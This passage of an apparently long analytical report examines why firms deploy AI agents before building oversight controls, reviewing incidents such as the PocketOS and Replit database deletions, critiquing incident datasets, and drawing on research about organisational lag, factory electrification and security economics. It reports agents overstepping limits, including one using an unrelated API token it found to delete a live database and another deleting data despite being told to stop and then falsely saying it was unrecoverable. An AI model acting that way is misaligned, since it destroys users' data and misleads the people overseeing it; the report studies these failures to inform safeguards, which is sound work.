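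It is also unclear how much the rule would help. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Even a review of access wouldn't necessarily cover each action. A colleague could approve an engineer's access on Monday, and nobody might review the command when the engineer's agent deletes an environment on Thursday. Requiring a second person to approve each deletion would address this failure more directly.

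### Amazon's retail outages

Three months later, in March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Roytburg traces a crash to inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old internal wiki. Amazon responded with more human review.

The company said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. But Fortune (2026), citing CNBC and the Financial Times, reported that internal documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone removed the reference to AI before the staff meeting to discuss the outages.

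The most relevant evidence is an internal Amazon note, which OSnews quotes from an Ars Technica article. The note listed, among the contributing factors, new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Amazon's staff wrote it for colleagues and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and it comes close to an admission that the company began using the technology before it had the controls. The note doesn't refer specifically to agents, though, and AI-assisted changes can include code that a model suggested and an engineer checked, edited and released.

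Bad advice from a wiki is also a different kind of failure from the Cost Explorer outage. An agent that only gives advice needs no permission to change anything, so least privilege would not have helped. Testing the proposed change and limiting how much of the website one change could affect would have been useful controls.

### PocketOS: a key the agent found for itself

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent ran in Cursor, a popular programming tool, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented the database from Railway, a hosting company. PocketOS and Railway both published detailed accounts, so this case is unusually easy to check.

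The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. To do that, it needed an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. The agent used it to delete the volume in nine seconds. Crane had created the token himself to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know that it could also delete databases.

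Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the token was on the user's machine. The token therefore belonged to PocketOS. Neither Cursor nor Railway had given it to the agent, and no one at PocketOS had meant the agent to use it.

A list of an agent's permissions can be misleading. In a survey, PocketOS could honestly have answered that its agent was working in a test environment, but the agent could do whatever any key on that computer allowed. To restrict a coding agent, a firm has to search the machine for old credentials as well as limit the ones it issues.

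Cursor's instructions didn't prevent the deletion either. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it said it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. That rule covers commands in git, the system programmers use to keep versions of their code. The deletion went through Railway, so on a literal reading the rule didn't forbid it. A ban on deleting anything would have covered this case, but the agent could still have disobeyed it.

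The agent's answer, which Crane treats as a confession, is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain itself writes a plausible explanation that may not match what produced the action. The command is much better evidence, and the versions Crane and Railway published match.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have limited the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token gives full access. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace, or to a single project and environment, and says this one had the widest scope available. Railway also concedes that its token page didn't make the choice obvious.

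Railway seems to be right that narrower tokens existed. But Crane's complaint about operations is still fair, because those tokens limit where a program can act but apparently not what it can do there. Web domains usually belong to the live site, so a token restricted to the live environment could have managed the domains and might still have been able to delete the database.

The clearest gap was on Railway's side, and it harmed Railway's customer. When a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could undo the deletion. Deletions through the API had no such delay. Railway had designed the API for scripts, whose authors knew in advance what each command would do. Agents had been using Railway "for a while", according to Abdelwahab, before the API offered the same protection as the website.

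Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to backups. Crane had instead demanded a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. An undo period is easier to add to a service that thousands of automated scripts depend on, because nobody has to confirm each deletion. It makes recovery easier, but an agent could still take PocketOS offline, and its customers would have to wait until someone noticed and restored the data.

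Crane at first believed that the backups had been deleted with the database, and restored a three-month-old copy. Customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings, and he spent a day helping to rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, which Tom's Hardware also reports. According to Abdelwahab, the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and the deletion had only made the ordinary ones look unavailable. But for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so the backups were little help to the rental firms on a busy Saturday.

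### Replit: an instruction to stop

An earlier failure had many of the same features. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from the online programming service Replit. He described the project in posts on X. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it then deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

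The agent could reach the live data because Replit did not automatically separate it from the data used for development. Only an instruction in a conversation protected the database. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and it worked. Users need to know about backups from a source other than the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent could plan but not make changes. Both ideas are long established in software, but Replit sold the agent to people who might never have heard of them, so the company had more reason than most to build them in from the start.

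### A television season that an agent may not have deleted

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. According to *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026), the newspaper's unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the finished episodes. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown and postponed the show until 2027. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that TV4 said on the first day that it knew nothing about AI being involved.

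TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed a human mistake and a failed backup. Landymore points out that this didn't rule out AI altogether. But *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 later investigated and found that AI had played no part. TV4 and Mastiff may prefer to blame an ordinary mistake rather than a runaway agent, and no outsider has checked the investigation. Even so, a named executive and an investigation are better evidence than unconfirmed claims from anonymous sources. The incident should not count as damage by an agent unless new evidence appears.

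The missing control was a tested backup, which would have saved the edited season whether a person or an agent deleted it. The raw footage survived, but the backup of the edited version didn't work, so the editors had to cut the whole season again.

### Binance: an AI tool in an attacker's hands

Attackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance within minutes on 29 October 2026. They had used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). The breach began in June and spread during September and October to the systems of engineers who worked on the company's wallets, The Straits Times reports in *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

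This attack is weak evidence about unsupervised agents, because people planned it and the AI tool was only one step in it. The Straits Times notes that fake job interviews are a well-known hacking technique. The more basic failure was poor monitoring, since the attackers had access for about four months before they took any money.

Binance has since rebuilt systems and retired credentials connected with the affected engineers, and is spending more on AI-enabled detection (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). An internal AI tool can be useful to attackers as well as to staff because it already has access to the firm's systems. A firm that lists its agents should therefore also ask what each could do for someone with an employee's stolen login.

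### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

The largest collection of such failures comes from Cyera, a data-security company. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) started with 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from existing databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions among developers. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned the records, picked out the relevant cases and sorted them, and Cyera's researchers then reviewed and adjusted the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system did direct harm without an outside attacker.

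| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or destroyed code | 65 |
| Poor access control, bypassed guardrails or escalated privileges | 59 |
| Disrupted a service or physical operations | 30 |
| Silently corrupted or fabricated data or results | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 |

The categories add up to 218, which is 30 more than the total. Some cases may belong to two categories, although Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. Deletion accounts for about a third of cases whichever number is used. They attribute the deletions overwhelmingly to coding agents that worked without a confirmation step, as at PocketOS and Replit.

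The table mostly sorts cases by the harm they did, and only its access-control category describes a cause, so it can't show which missing control was most common. PocketOS, for example, appears under deletion, but its broad token was just as much a failure of access control. Counting the missing controls would require reviewing each case to see which controls would have prevented the damage.

The financial cases show another missing control, an automatic spending limit. One coding agent kept retrying a task and spent $4,200 in three hours because nothing stopped it. Three other cases each involved a $47,000 bill from an agent caught in a loop. These could be separate incidents at three firms, but it is at least as likely that some of the entries describe the same one. The write-up doesn't explain how the researchers removed duplicates, and it gives no error rate for the model's sorting.

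Two of the cases can be checked against the companies' own accounts, and the write-up conflicts with both. It presents two AWS outages as fact and omits Amazon's denial of the second. It also says that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway had announced a month before the write-up that it had recovered everything. Neither error changes the total, but they suggest that some entries rely on the first dramatic report and omit later corrections.

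The collection is also broader than the term "agent" suggests. It includes robotaxis that froze in traffic and a Sears customer-service chatbot whose records were left in a publicly accessible database, a leak that did not involve any decision by an agent. Other entries are complaints that individual users posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In one, a user reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had moved about 1,446 dollar-linked coins between two of the user's own trading accounts without permission. The agent overreached in that case, but the incident is not evidence about oversight at a firm.

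The study describes the 188 cases as ones without an outside attacker, while a post by Cyera on a developers' website describes them as the ones that "hit production". These descriptions aren't equivalent, because an agent can damage a test system without an attacker.

Cyera has a commercial interest in the result, which gives it a reason to include borderline cases. Two months after the study, it published *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), part of a series that promoted the launch of Agent Guardian, its product for controlling agents. Readers can still look up many of the cases themselves.

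The study found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a steep rise from December. Halamish and Tokarev link the rise to businesses' adoption of coding agents, which seems plausible. But if the number of agents grew faster than the number of failures, failures per agent fell even as the total rose. Journalists and programmers may also have become more likely to report failures once the topic was popular.

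### How other databases record the same events

The AI Incident Database, which collects published reports of harm involving AI, treats disputed claims more carefully. Its entry on the AWS outage, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), describes Kiro's role as alleged, includes Amazon's denial and notes that the date is approximate. Its entry on PocketOS, AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, attaches three reports and says the deletion reportedly happened.

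The database's labels are less careful than its descriptions. An automated classifier labeled AI as the main cause of the AWS case, which Amazon disputes. A researcher who counted cases by that label would side against Amazon without considering its reply. The number of attached reports can also mislead. The AWS entry has five, but one is Amazon's statement and at least three others repeat what the Financial Times found, so those three aren't independent confirmation.

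The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies incidents from the news. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the monitor's AI-written summary, is dated 27 April, three days after the deletion, and reports significant data loss. Automated collection helps people spot new kinds of failure quickly, but the early reports it gathers are often the least accurate. For example, someone relying only on reports published up to 14 October would have wrongly recorded the Swedish television season as an agent's work.

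The totals from these collections aren't independent, because Cyera took cases from both the AI Incident Database and the OECD. A narrower catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach and deception. In 25 of them, the agent showed both. Cyera's total is about four times as large, but this doesn't show that Cyera exaggerated, because the catalogue doesn't select cases by the damage done. It can exclude an agent that caused great damage by mistakenly treating an action as permitted, and include one that hid a minor shortcut without costing anyone money.

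### The failures that never become cases

The well-documented PocketOS case is enough to show that serious harm can occur without limits on token permissions and instant deletion. In the AWS, Railway and Replit cases, companies added a control only after an incident involving an agent, though Amazon says an engineer caused its incident. Such cases can't show how often this happens, however many there are.

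Public cases can't show what share of firms deployed agents without a way to undo their mistakes, or how many firms had one and avoided harm, because firms that recover may not report it. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a live database at each of 100 firms. Fifty can't undo the deletion, so they lose data and their founders post about it. The other 50 restore the database within minutes and tell nobody. Someone collecting public cases would find only the 50 firms without the control, and would find the same 50 whether 5,000 other firms had quietly recovered or none had.

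Some failures also go unreported because firms hide them or never notice. Halamish and Tokarev think this is especially common when agents expose secrets or gain access they shouldn't have, since nothing visibly breaks. Deletions are hard to miss, which may be one reason they make up the largest category.

Suppliers could provide some of the missing data. Railway now holds every deleted volume for 48 hours, so it should be able to count how many deletions customers reverse. If it could also identify which commands came from agents, it could estimate how often agents delete something they shouldn't, including at firms where the control worked and nobody reported the incident publicly.

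## Does organisational change usually trail new technology?

Organisations have often installed a new technology years before changing how they work to suit it. Researchers have found this in libraries, in electrified factories and, more recently, in plants that use industrial AI. But they mostly studied changes that make a technology more productive, rather than controls that prevent harm. It would therefore be unsurprising if oversight of AI agents also lagged, but these findings don't prove that it does.

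### Eighty-five public libraries

Organisational lag is the finding that organisations adopt technical innovations faster than administrative ones. Damanpour and Evan (1984) tested it on 85 American public libraries in *Organizational Innovation and Performance*. In *Innovation in Research Libraries*, Jantz (2014) defines technical innovations as new products or services for users, and administrative ones as changes to how the staff's work is organised. For a library, starting to lend films is a technical innovation, and merging two departments is an administrative one.

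Damanpour's doctoral thesis, *Technical versus Administrative Rates of Organizational Innovation* (1983), describes the measures and also covers 85 libraries. Damanpour sent a questionnaire to 158 libraries, each serving at least 50,000 people, in six north-eastern states. The 85 that returned usable answers reported which innovations they had implemented between 1970 and 1982, rated the effectiveness of each, and gave information about their structure and performance. On average, they had implemented more technical than administrative innovations, and the difference was greater in larger libraries.

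Both studies found a larger lag in libraries that performed poorly. That doesn't prove the lag caused the poor performance, because a library short of money may struggle both to reorganise its staff and to serve its readers. The link also depends on the measure of performance. Damanpour found that innovation had no significant effect on a measure of efficiency.

Five years later, Damanpour, Szabat and Evan (1989) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *The Relationship between Types of Innovation and Organizational Performance*. They analysed 85 public libraries over consecutive periods and found that administrative changes led to technical ones.

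Both results can hold, because one administrative change can lead to several technical ones. For example, a library might create an outreach department in 1972, which then starts a mobile library, a film collection and a telephone enquiry service over the next four years. By 1976 the library has three technical innovations and one administrative one, which counts as an organisational lag even though the administrative change came first. Damanpour and Evan had already seen signs of this in 1984, when they found that administrative innovations triggered technical ones more readily than the reverse.

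Organisational lag in these studies is the difference between the numbers of each kind of innovation a library adopts. Oversight lag is the time between starting to use a technology and setting the rules for it. A library that computerises its loans in March and decides in September who may look up a borrower's record has an oversight lag of six months, but no organisational lag, because it has adopted one innovation of each kind. The library studies therefore can't show how often organisations start using a technology before they have the rules for it.

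The 1989 result also does not show that libraries had the right rules in advance. An outreach department may lead a library to start a film collection before anyone has thought about what to do with damaged films.

Later research supports the narrower claim that organisations do better when they combine different kinds of innovation. In *Combinative Effects of Innovation Types and Organizational Performance*, Damanpour, Walker and Avellaneda (2009) followed 428 British public service organisations for four years. Concentrating on one type of innovation every year harmed performance, while keeping the same mix from year to year made no difference. This is evidence for balance, but it gives little indication of which change should come first.

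### Forty years from the first motor to the new factory

Complementary investment is spending on the processes, skills and organisation that a technology needs to work well. The standard example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. David and Wright (1999) retell and extend his account in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

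In most factories of the 1870s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

Thomas Edison began selling electric power, which his stations generated with dynamos, in 1882. A factory probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery the following year. At first, manufacturers changed only the source of power and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and turned the same shafts. One of them drove 1,200 looms. In 1900, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical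 power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

The larger gains from electricity required a different kind of factory building. Once each machine had its own motor, a factory no longer needed overhead shafts or walls strong enough to support them. Owners could build on a single storey, arrange machines in the order of the work, and alter one section without stopping the rest. Such factories became common only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first factory motor. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year, after some thirty years of growth below 1% a year.

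The newsletter article *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that the delay occurred because the old factories still worked. An owner with a sound building full of shafts and belts would have lost money by tearing it down, even if a new one would have been better.

Factory redesign was not the only reason productivity grew faster in the 1920s than before. David and Wright point out that electricity became much cheaper in real terms during the First World War. They also stress that mass immigration from Europe ended, which pushed industrial wages 50 to 70% higher relative to other prices and changed how firms hired and kept workers. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, finds large gains for factories that adopted electricity and emphasises finance and infrastructure in explaining why many others did not.

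Part of an oversight lag could come from controls that firms can't easily buy yet, rather than from carelessness, much as some factory owners had no cheap electricity in their town. Official guidance on agent identity is unfinished, and common login systems handle agents poorly. That excuse is weaker for a spending cap or a list of agents, which need no new technology.

### Why productivity can fall first

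Computers followed a similar pattern. *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002) found that, in American firms, computers, reorganised work and new products or services were each worth more when a firm also had the others. Firms chose whether to combine them, so good management may explain part of the advantage of doing so.

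Reorganising work costs money before it brings any return, and company accounts record much of the spending but not what it bought. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson therefore proposed a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity falls at first and later rises above its old level.

A firm might have 100 staff who each handle ten complaints a week, or 1,000 in total. If it buys new software and ten of the staff spend a year rewriting procedures, tidying customer records and training their colleagues, the firm handles only 900 complaints a week, and its measured productivity falls by 10%. But those ten are producing better processes, which the figures leave out. If that work is worth as much as the 100 complaints a week they would have handled, true productivity hasn't fallen.

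The accounts understate the improvement in productivity at first and overstate it later. Suppose that in the third year the same 100 staff handle 1,200 complaints a week, which puts measured productivity 20% above where it started. Part of that gain is the return on the earlier investment in building new processes, but the accounts count only the staff as an input, so the whole gain appears as higher productivity.

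McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found evidence of the pattern among listed American companies, for investments such as software and research. From their own study of factories, McElheran and colleagues argue that the early fall is mostly real, because new technology disrupts the way plants work and they produce less for a while.

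### Industrial AI and the routines it displaced

McElheran and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory survey of manufacturing plants. Their main sample covers about 28,500 plants in 2021. Most of the AI was predictive, such as systems that inspect products with cameras or forecast when a machine will need repair. A second dataset covers AI use in 2017 and performance from 2012 onwards for about 55,000 manufacturing firms. Neither dataset includes agents built on language models, which came later.

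A simple comparison of plants with and without AI would mislead, because well-run plants may be more likely to adopt it. The researchers therefore estimated the effect in three ways. They measured AI use with an index and reported the effect of a rise of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between plants.

| Method | Estimated change in productivity |
|---|---|
| Compare plants in 2021, allowing for size, age, capital, management and other differences | 1.3% lower |
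| Compare each firm in 2017 with itself in 2012, when AI use was close to zero | About 2% lower |
| Use plants' access to AI expertise to isolate the effect of AI | 44% lower |

The 44% figure was estimated using instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that makes a plant more likely to use AI but doesn't otherwise affect its productivity. The researchers used whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using it. Plants without this barrier scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. If AI is the only reason for the lower output, dividing one difference by the other implies that a full standard deviation increase in AI use would cut output per worker by more than half. The estimated loss is 44% when capital is also taken into account.

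Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any mistake. If half of the 6% difference had some other cause, the estimated loss per worker would be far too large. For example, managers who have never seriously considered AI won't complain that they lack the skills for it, and their plants may be less productive anyway. The researchers checked for such problems by looking at workshops that make small custom orders and at firms with a single plant. In both groups, expertise made no clear difference to AI use or productivity, as one would expect if expertise affects productivity only through AI.

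Even so, the 44% applies only to the roughly 3% of plants that used AI heavily because they had the expertise and would not have done so without it. These plants tended to have digitised less of their information than the average plant, so they were probably badly prepared. All three methods show a loss, but its size is much less certain than its existence.

Among surviving firms, those that used more AI in 2017 grew faster afterwards. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 0.8% more growth in employment over the next four years, and with slightly faster growth in sales and output per worker. The comparison leaves out firms that closed during those years, so it probably overstates AI's benefits.

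The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old. Using the expertise method again, McElheran and colleagues found that AI reduced older plants' use of structured management practices by about 0.8 standard deviations relative to younger plants. These practices are routines for tracking production and dealing with problems. Reviews of performance figures by non-managers declined in particular, as did general awareness of production targets.

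McElheran and colleagues describe earlier research at a car plant where workers wrote the problems they noticed on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to fix the process for everyone. Such routines are a form of supervision. If a camera takes over quality checks and the staff stop reviewing the figures, fewer people can notice when the camera is wrong. A plant can therefore lose some of its existing supervision just when it needs new supervision for the AI.

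The same could happen at the retailer with the refund agent. A supervisor used to read a sample of the clerks' refunds every morning. When the agent takes over, the clerks move to other work and the morning check stops, because nobody decided who should check the agent. A survey would record that the retailer has no monitoring for its agent, but not that it used to have a good way to catch wrong refunds.

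In the April 2025 version of their paper, McElheran and colleagues attribute about a third of the older plants' loss to the abandoned practices. In the December version, they attribute roughly half to them, using the same estimates. The December version divides the 32% loss from the abandoned practices by the total loss of 68%, but percentage losses don't add up that way. A plant that makes 100 units and loses 32% makes 68. It must then lose another 53% to reach 32, the output left after a 68% total loss, so the other causes did considerably more damage than the abandoned practices. A third is the better figure because the April version used logarithms, which allow successive losses to be added.

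Even a third is a rough estimate. The researchers took the effect of good management from other research, including an experiment in Indian factories, rather than measuring how much productivity these plants lost by dropping the practices. They also inferred from differences between plants in 2021 that plants had dropped the practices, without observing individual plants do so.

The finding seems to conflict with another of their results, but both can be true. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a short paper on the same survey, reports that 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and that plants with more structured production management were more likely to use it. A well-run plant can adopt AI, drop some of its management routines and still have more of them than plants without AI. Comparing only users with non-users would therefore show better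 supervision among the users, but not the decline.

### Buying a control and switching it on

Some of the delay comes after a firm has bought the technology. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) examined information technologies that many firms acquire but few put to use. They call the difference between total acquisitions and total deployments over time the assimilation gap. Counting only purchases greatly overstates how far such a technology has spread.

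Counting purchases instead of use can make the oversight problem look larger or smaller than it is. A firm that has bought an agent but never connected it to a live system doesn't need to monitor it yet. A firm that has bought monitoring software but never set up the alarms isn't monitoring anything. If 100 firms buy agents and 60 of them buy monitoring software, 60% appear to be covered. But if only 50 of the firms use their agents in live systems, and 15 of those have working alarms, then 30% of the firms with live agents are covered.

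According to Swanson, who quotes their definition, Fichman and Kemerer noted that researchers could measure the gap between any two events in the process. For agents, the useful gap is between the two events that define oversight lag. A chart with one line for each event would show how many firms were running agents without the control at any date.

*The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations* (1997) describes the burden of learning a complex technology as a barrier that keeps many organisations from adopting it. This barrier often delayed the adoption of older business software. An employee can now start an agent by switching on a feature in office software, which takes very little learning, but setting the agent's permissions properly still takes a specialist. Agents may therefore spread faster than the knowledge of how to control them.

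### The first few months after installation

Marcie Tyre and Wanda Orlikowski studied three manufacturing and service organisations for their paper *Windows of Opportunity* (1994). They found that users explore and modify a new process technology for a fairly brief period after it arrives, and that routine then makes further changes harder. This differs from the slow but steady catching up that the electrification story might suggest.

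*Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a burst of activity as people solve unexpected problems, then a dramatic decline after the first few months. People begin to take the technology for granted and turn back to ordinary production. Later bursts occur when users return to unsolved problems or face new ones.

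This is discouraging for a firm that plans to add controls later. Say the retailer launches its refund agent in March and intends to build an audit log once things settle down. By July they have, but the engineers who connected the agent are working on something else, the staff have learned to work around its faults, and adding a log would mean reopening a system that everyone regards as finished. The log was easiest to add in April, when people were still making changes every week.

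It also matters for how firms catch up. The earlier example of a constant gap assumed that every firm adds its controls after exactly one year. Suppose instead that firms without a control have a 20% chance of adding it in each of the first four months, and a 2% chance in each later month. After four months, 59% have the control. After a year, the share is only 65%. If the chance had stayed at 20% a month, the share would be 93%.

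Under that pattern, the average lag would describe almost no firms, because most would add the control quickly and a large minority would go without it for years. The study of oversight lag described earlier could test this by checking whether firms become less likely to add a control the longer they have run an agent without it.

Three organisations are a small sample to generalise from, and firms may get more chances to adjust to agents than they did to a new machine. A supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year, and each replacement gives the firm a reason to test the agent again. An incident does too, as the PocketOS deletion did for Railway. Without waiting for an accident, a firm can decide before launch when it will make a second round of changes, and keep the engineers available for it.

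### How far the comparison holds

A firm that runs an agent through an employee's login is doing much the same as the mill in Taftville. The firm has replaced the worker but kept a system designed around the worker. In both cases the old arrangement works well enough at first, so nobody has to redesign anything before starting.

But the mill's old shafts only limited what its owners could gain from electricity, and a factory that put off its redesign was usually no worse off than it had been with steam. A retailer that puts off setting an agent's permissions can end up worse off than it was without the agent, because an employee's login can give the agent the power to do serious damage. Delay is therefore much less acceptable for the retailer, even if it is normal in both cases.

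The damage from delayed oversight can also fall on people outside the firm. A manufacturer with an inefficient layout bore the higher costs itself, so it had a good reason to fix the layout eventually. When PocketOS lost its database, car rental firms and their customers had to deal with the missing bookings. A firm that bears only part of the damage has less reason to hurry, a problem economists have studied in ordinary security spending. The history of factories therefore gives little reason to expect that firms will catch up on oversight without outside pressure.

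Firms can also see the need for a better layout more easily than the need for better oversight. The manufacturer could compare its costs with a rival's. An agent without an incident plan performs as well as one with a plan until something goes wrong, which may take years. Even then, the plan's benefit is a loss avoided, which productivity figures don't record. Money spent on the plan could therefore show up on a J-curve as the fall without the later rise.

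This contrast is weaker for some controls. A gate that catches wrong refunds saves the retailer money, and an agent with reliable limits can take on work the firm would otherwise keep for staff. Those controls are complementary investments, and firms are likely to build them for their own benefit. The longest delays are likely to be in controls that mainly protect other people, or that matter only when something has gone wrong. The survey evidence fits this loosely, since far more firms document an agent's purpose at setup than have a formal process for retiring it.

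The timescales also differ. Factory owners had to wait until it made sense to replace a building, but most controls for agents are software settings, records and procedures, which a firm can often put in place within weeks. The forty years between the first motors and the redesigned factories shouldn't be used to forecast how long firms will take with agents, or to excuse long delays in setting controls such as a spending cap.

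Famous examples probably make delays look more common than they are. Economists wrote about electrification because the long delay was puzzling, and a technology that organisations prepared for in time would have left no puzzle to explain. The library studies avoid this problem because Damanpour surveyed libraries without knowing in advance which had fallen behind. However, they measured the balance of innovations, not the timing of safeguards.

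The J-curve also makes early losses easier to accept as a step towards later gains. This is reasonable when the same firm bears the losses and receives the gains, but some losses fall on customers. If the retailer's agent sends a customer's address to a stranger in its second month, the stranger will still have that address two years later, even if the retailer by then has excellent controls and higher profits.

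## Why would a firm deploy first and build controls later?

A firm can make more money by launching an agent before its controls are ready than by waiting, even if it expects accidents and intends to build the controls later. The advantage is greatest when other people bear some of the losses. But many firms probably never make this calculation. Executives may press for a quick launch, or staff may set up agents without telling the security team. Some controls are hard to buy, and some managers argue that nobody can design good ones before watching an agent work.

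### A simple choice

In a hypothetical case, an agent earns a firm $50,000 a month. The controls it needs cost $200,000 and take six months to build. Until the controls work, there is a 2% chance each month that the agent causes a $1 million loss, so expected losses are $20,000 a month. Once the controls work, expected losses fall to $2,000 a month.

The firm can launch now and build the controls while the agent runs, or build them first and launch in six months. The two plans differ only in the first six months, when launching now earns $30,000 a month after expected losses, or $180,000 in total, and waiting earns nothing.

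Waiting is better only if expected losses without controls exceed the $50,000 a month that the agent earns. If an accident would cost $1 million, its probability would have to be above 5% a month. The price of the controls does not affect the choice because the firm pays it under both plans. The time needed to build them changes the size of the gain but not which plan is better. If the controls took a year to build, launching first would gain the firm $360,000, so slow controls make an early launch more attractive even though they leave the firm exposed for longer.

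Whether to build the controls at all depends on how long the firm will keep using the agent. The controls save $18,000 a month, so they pay for themselves in about 11 months. A firm that expects to replace its agent within ten months would lose money by building them. The agent's earnings don't affect this decision, because they are the same with or without controls.

The example treats the controls as a single package, which favours launching first. Suppose one of them, a cap on daily payments, takes a week to set up and halves expected losses. Waiting that week costs the firm about $7,000 in earnings, net of expected losses. The cap then reduces expected losses by $10,000 a month until the other controls are ready. The firm should therefore wait for the cap but launch before the other controls are ready.

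Expected losses also don't show the risk of ruin. Over six months, the chance of at least one $1 million accident is about 11%. A large company can treat that risk as a cost of $20,000 a month, but a single accident could put a firm with $800,000 in the bank out of business.

### When others bear half the loss

Suppose that half of any loss falls on customers or other outsiders. The firm's own expected losses drop to $10,000 a month, and it will launch first as long as total expected losses are below $100,000 a month. At $80,000, for example, the firm still gains $10,000 a month, while outsiders lose $40,000.

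The controls now save the firm only $9,000 a month, so they take about 22 months to pay back instead of 11. If the firm plans to use the agent for 18 months after finishing the controls, they would prevent $324,000 of losses but save the firm only $162,000. The firm would therefore not spend $200,000 on them, even though they would prevent more than that in losses. When outsiders bear some of the losses, the firm has more reason to launch early and may never build the controls.

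Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) describes how banks' behavior depended on who had the burden of proof when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal. In America, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

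The comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that liability affects both how much firms spend on security and how well they spend it.

Managers may not consider losses outside the firm at all. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues interviewed senior executives involved in security spending for *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015) and found that the executives gave such losses little, if any, consideration. A retailer deciding when to launch its refund agent might estimate what wrong refunds would cost it but leave out the harm to a customer whose address the agent sends to a stranger.

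### Waiting for information

A firm may also put off controls because it doesn't yet know which ones it needs. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn made this argument about computer security in 2003, using a hypothetical company.

The company has a security budget of $2.5 million. It has committed $1.5 million to basics such as firewalls and staff training, and its security chief wants to spend the other $1 million on consultants for the year. The consultants are equally likely to prevent losses of $40,000 or $200,000 a month. After one month the company will know which figure is right, and it can still hire them then for the same fee.

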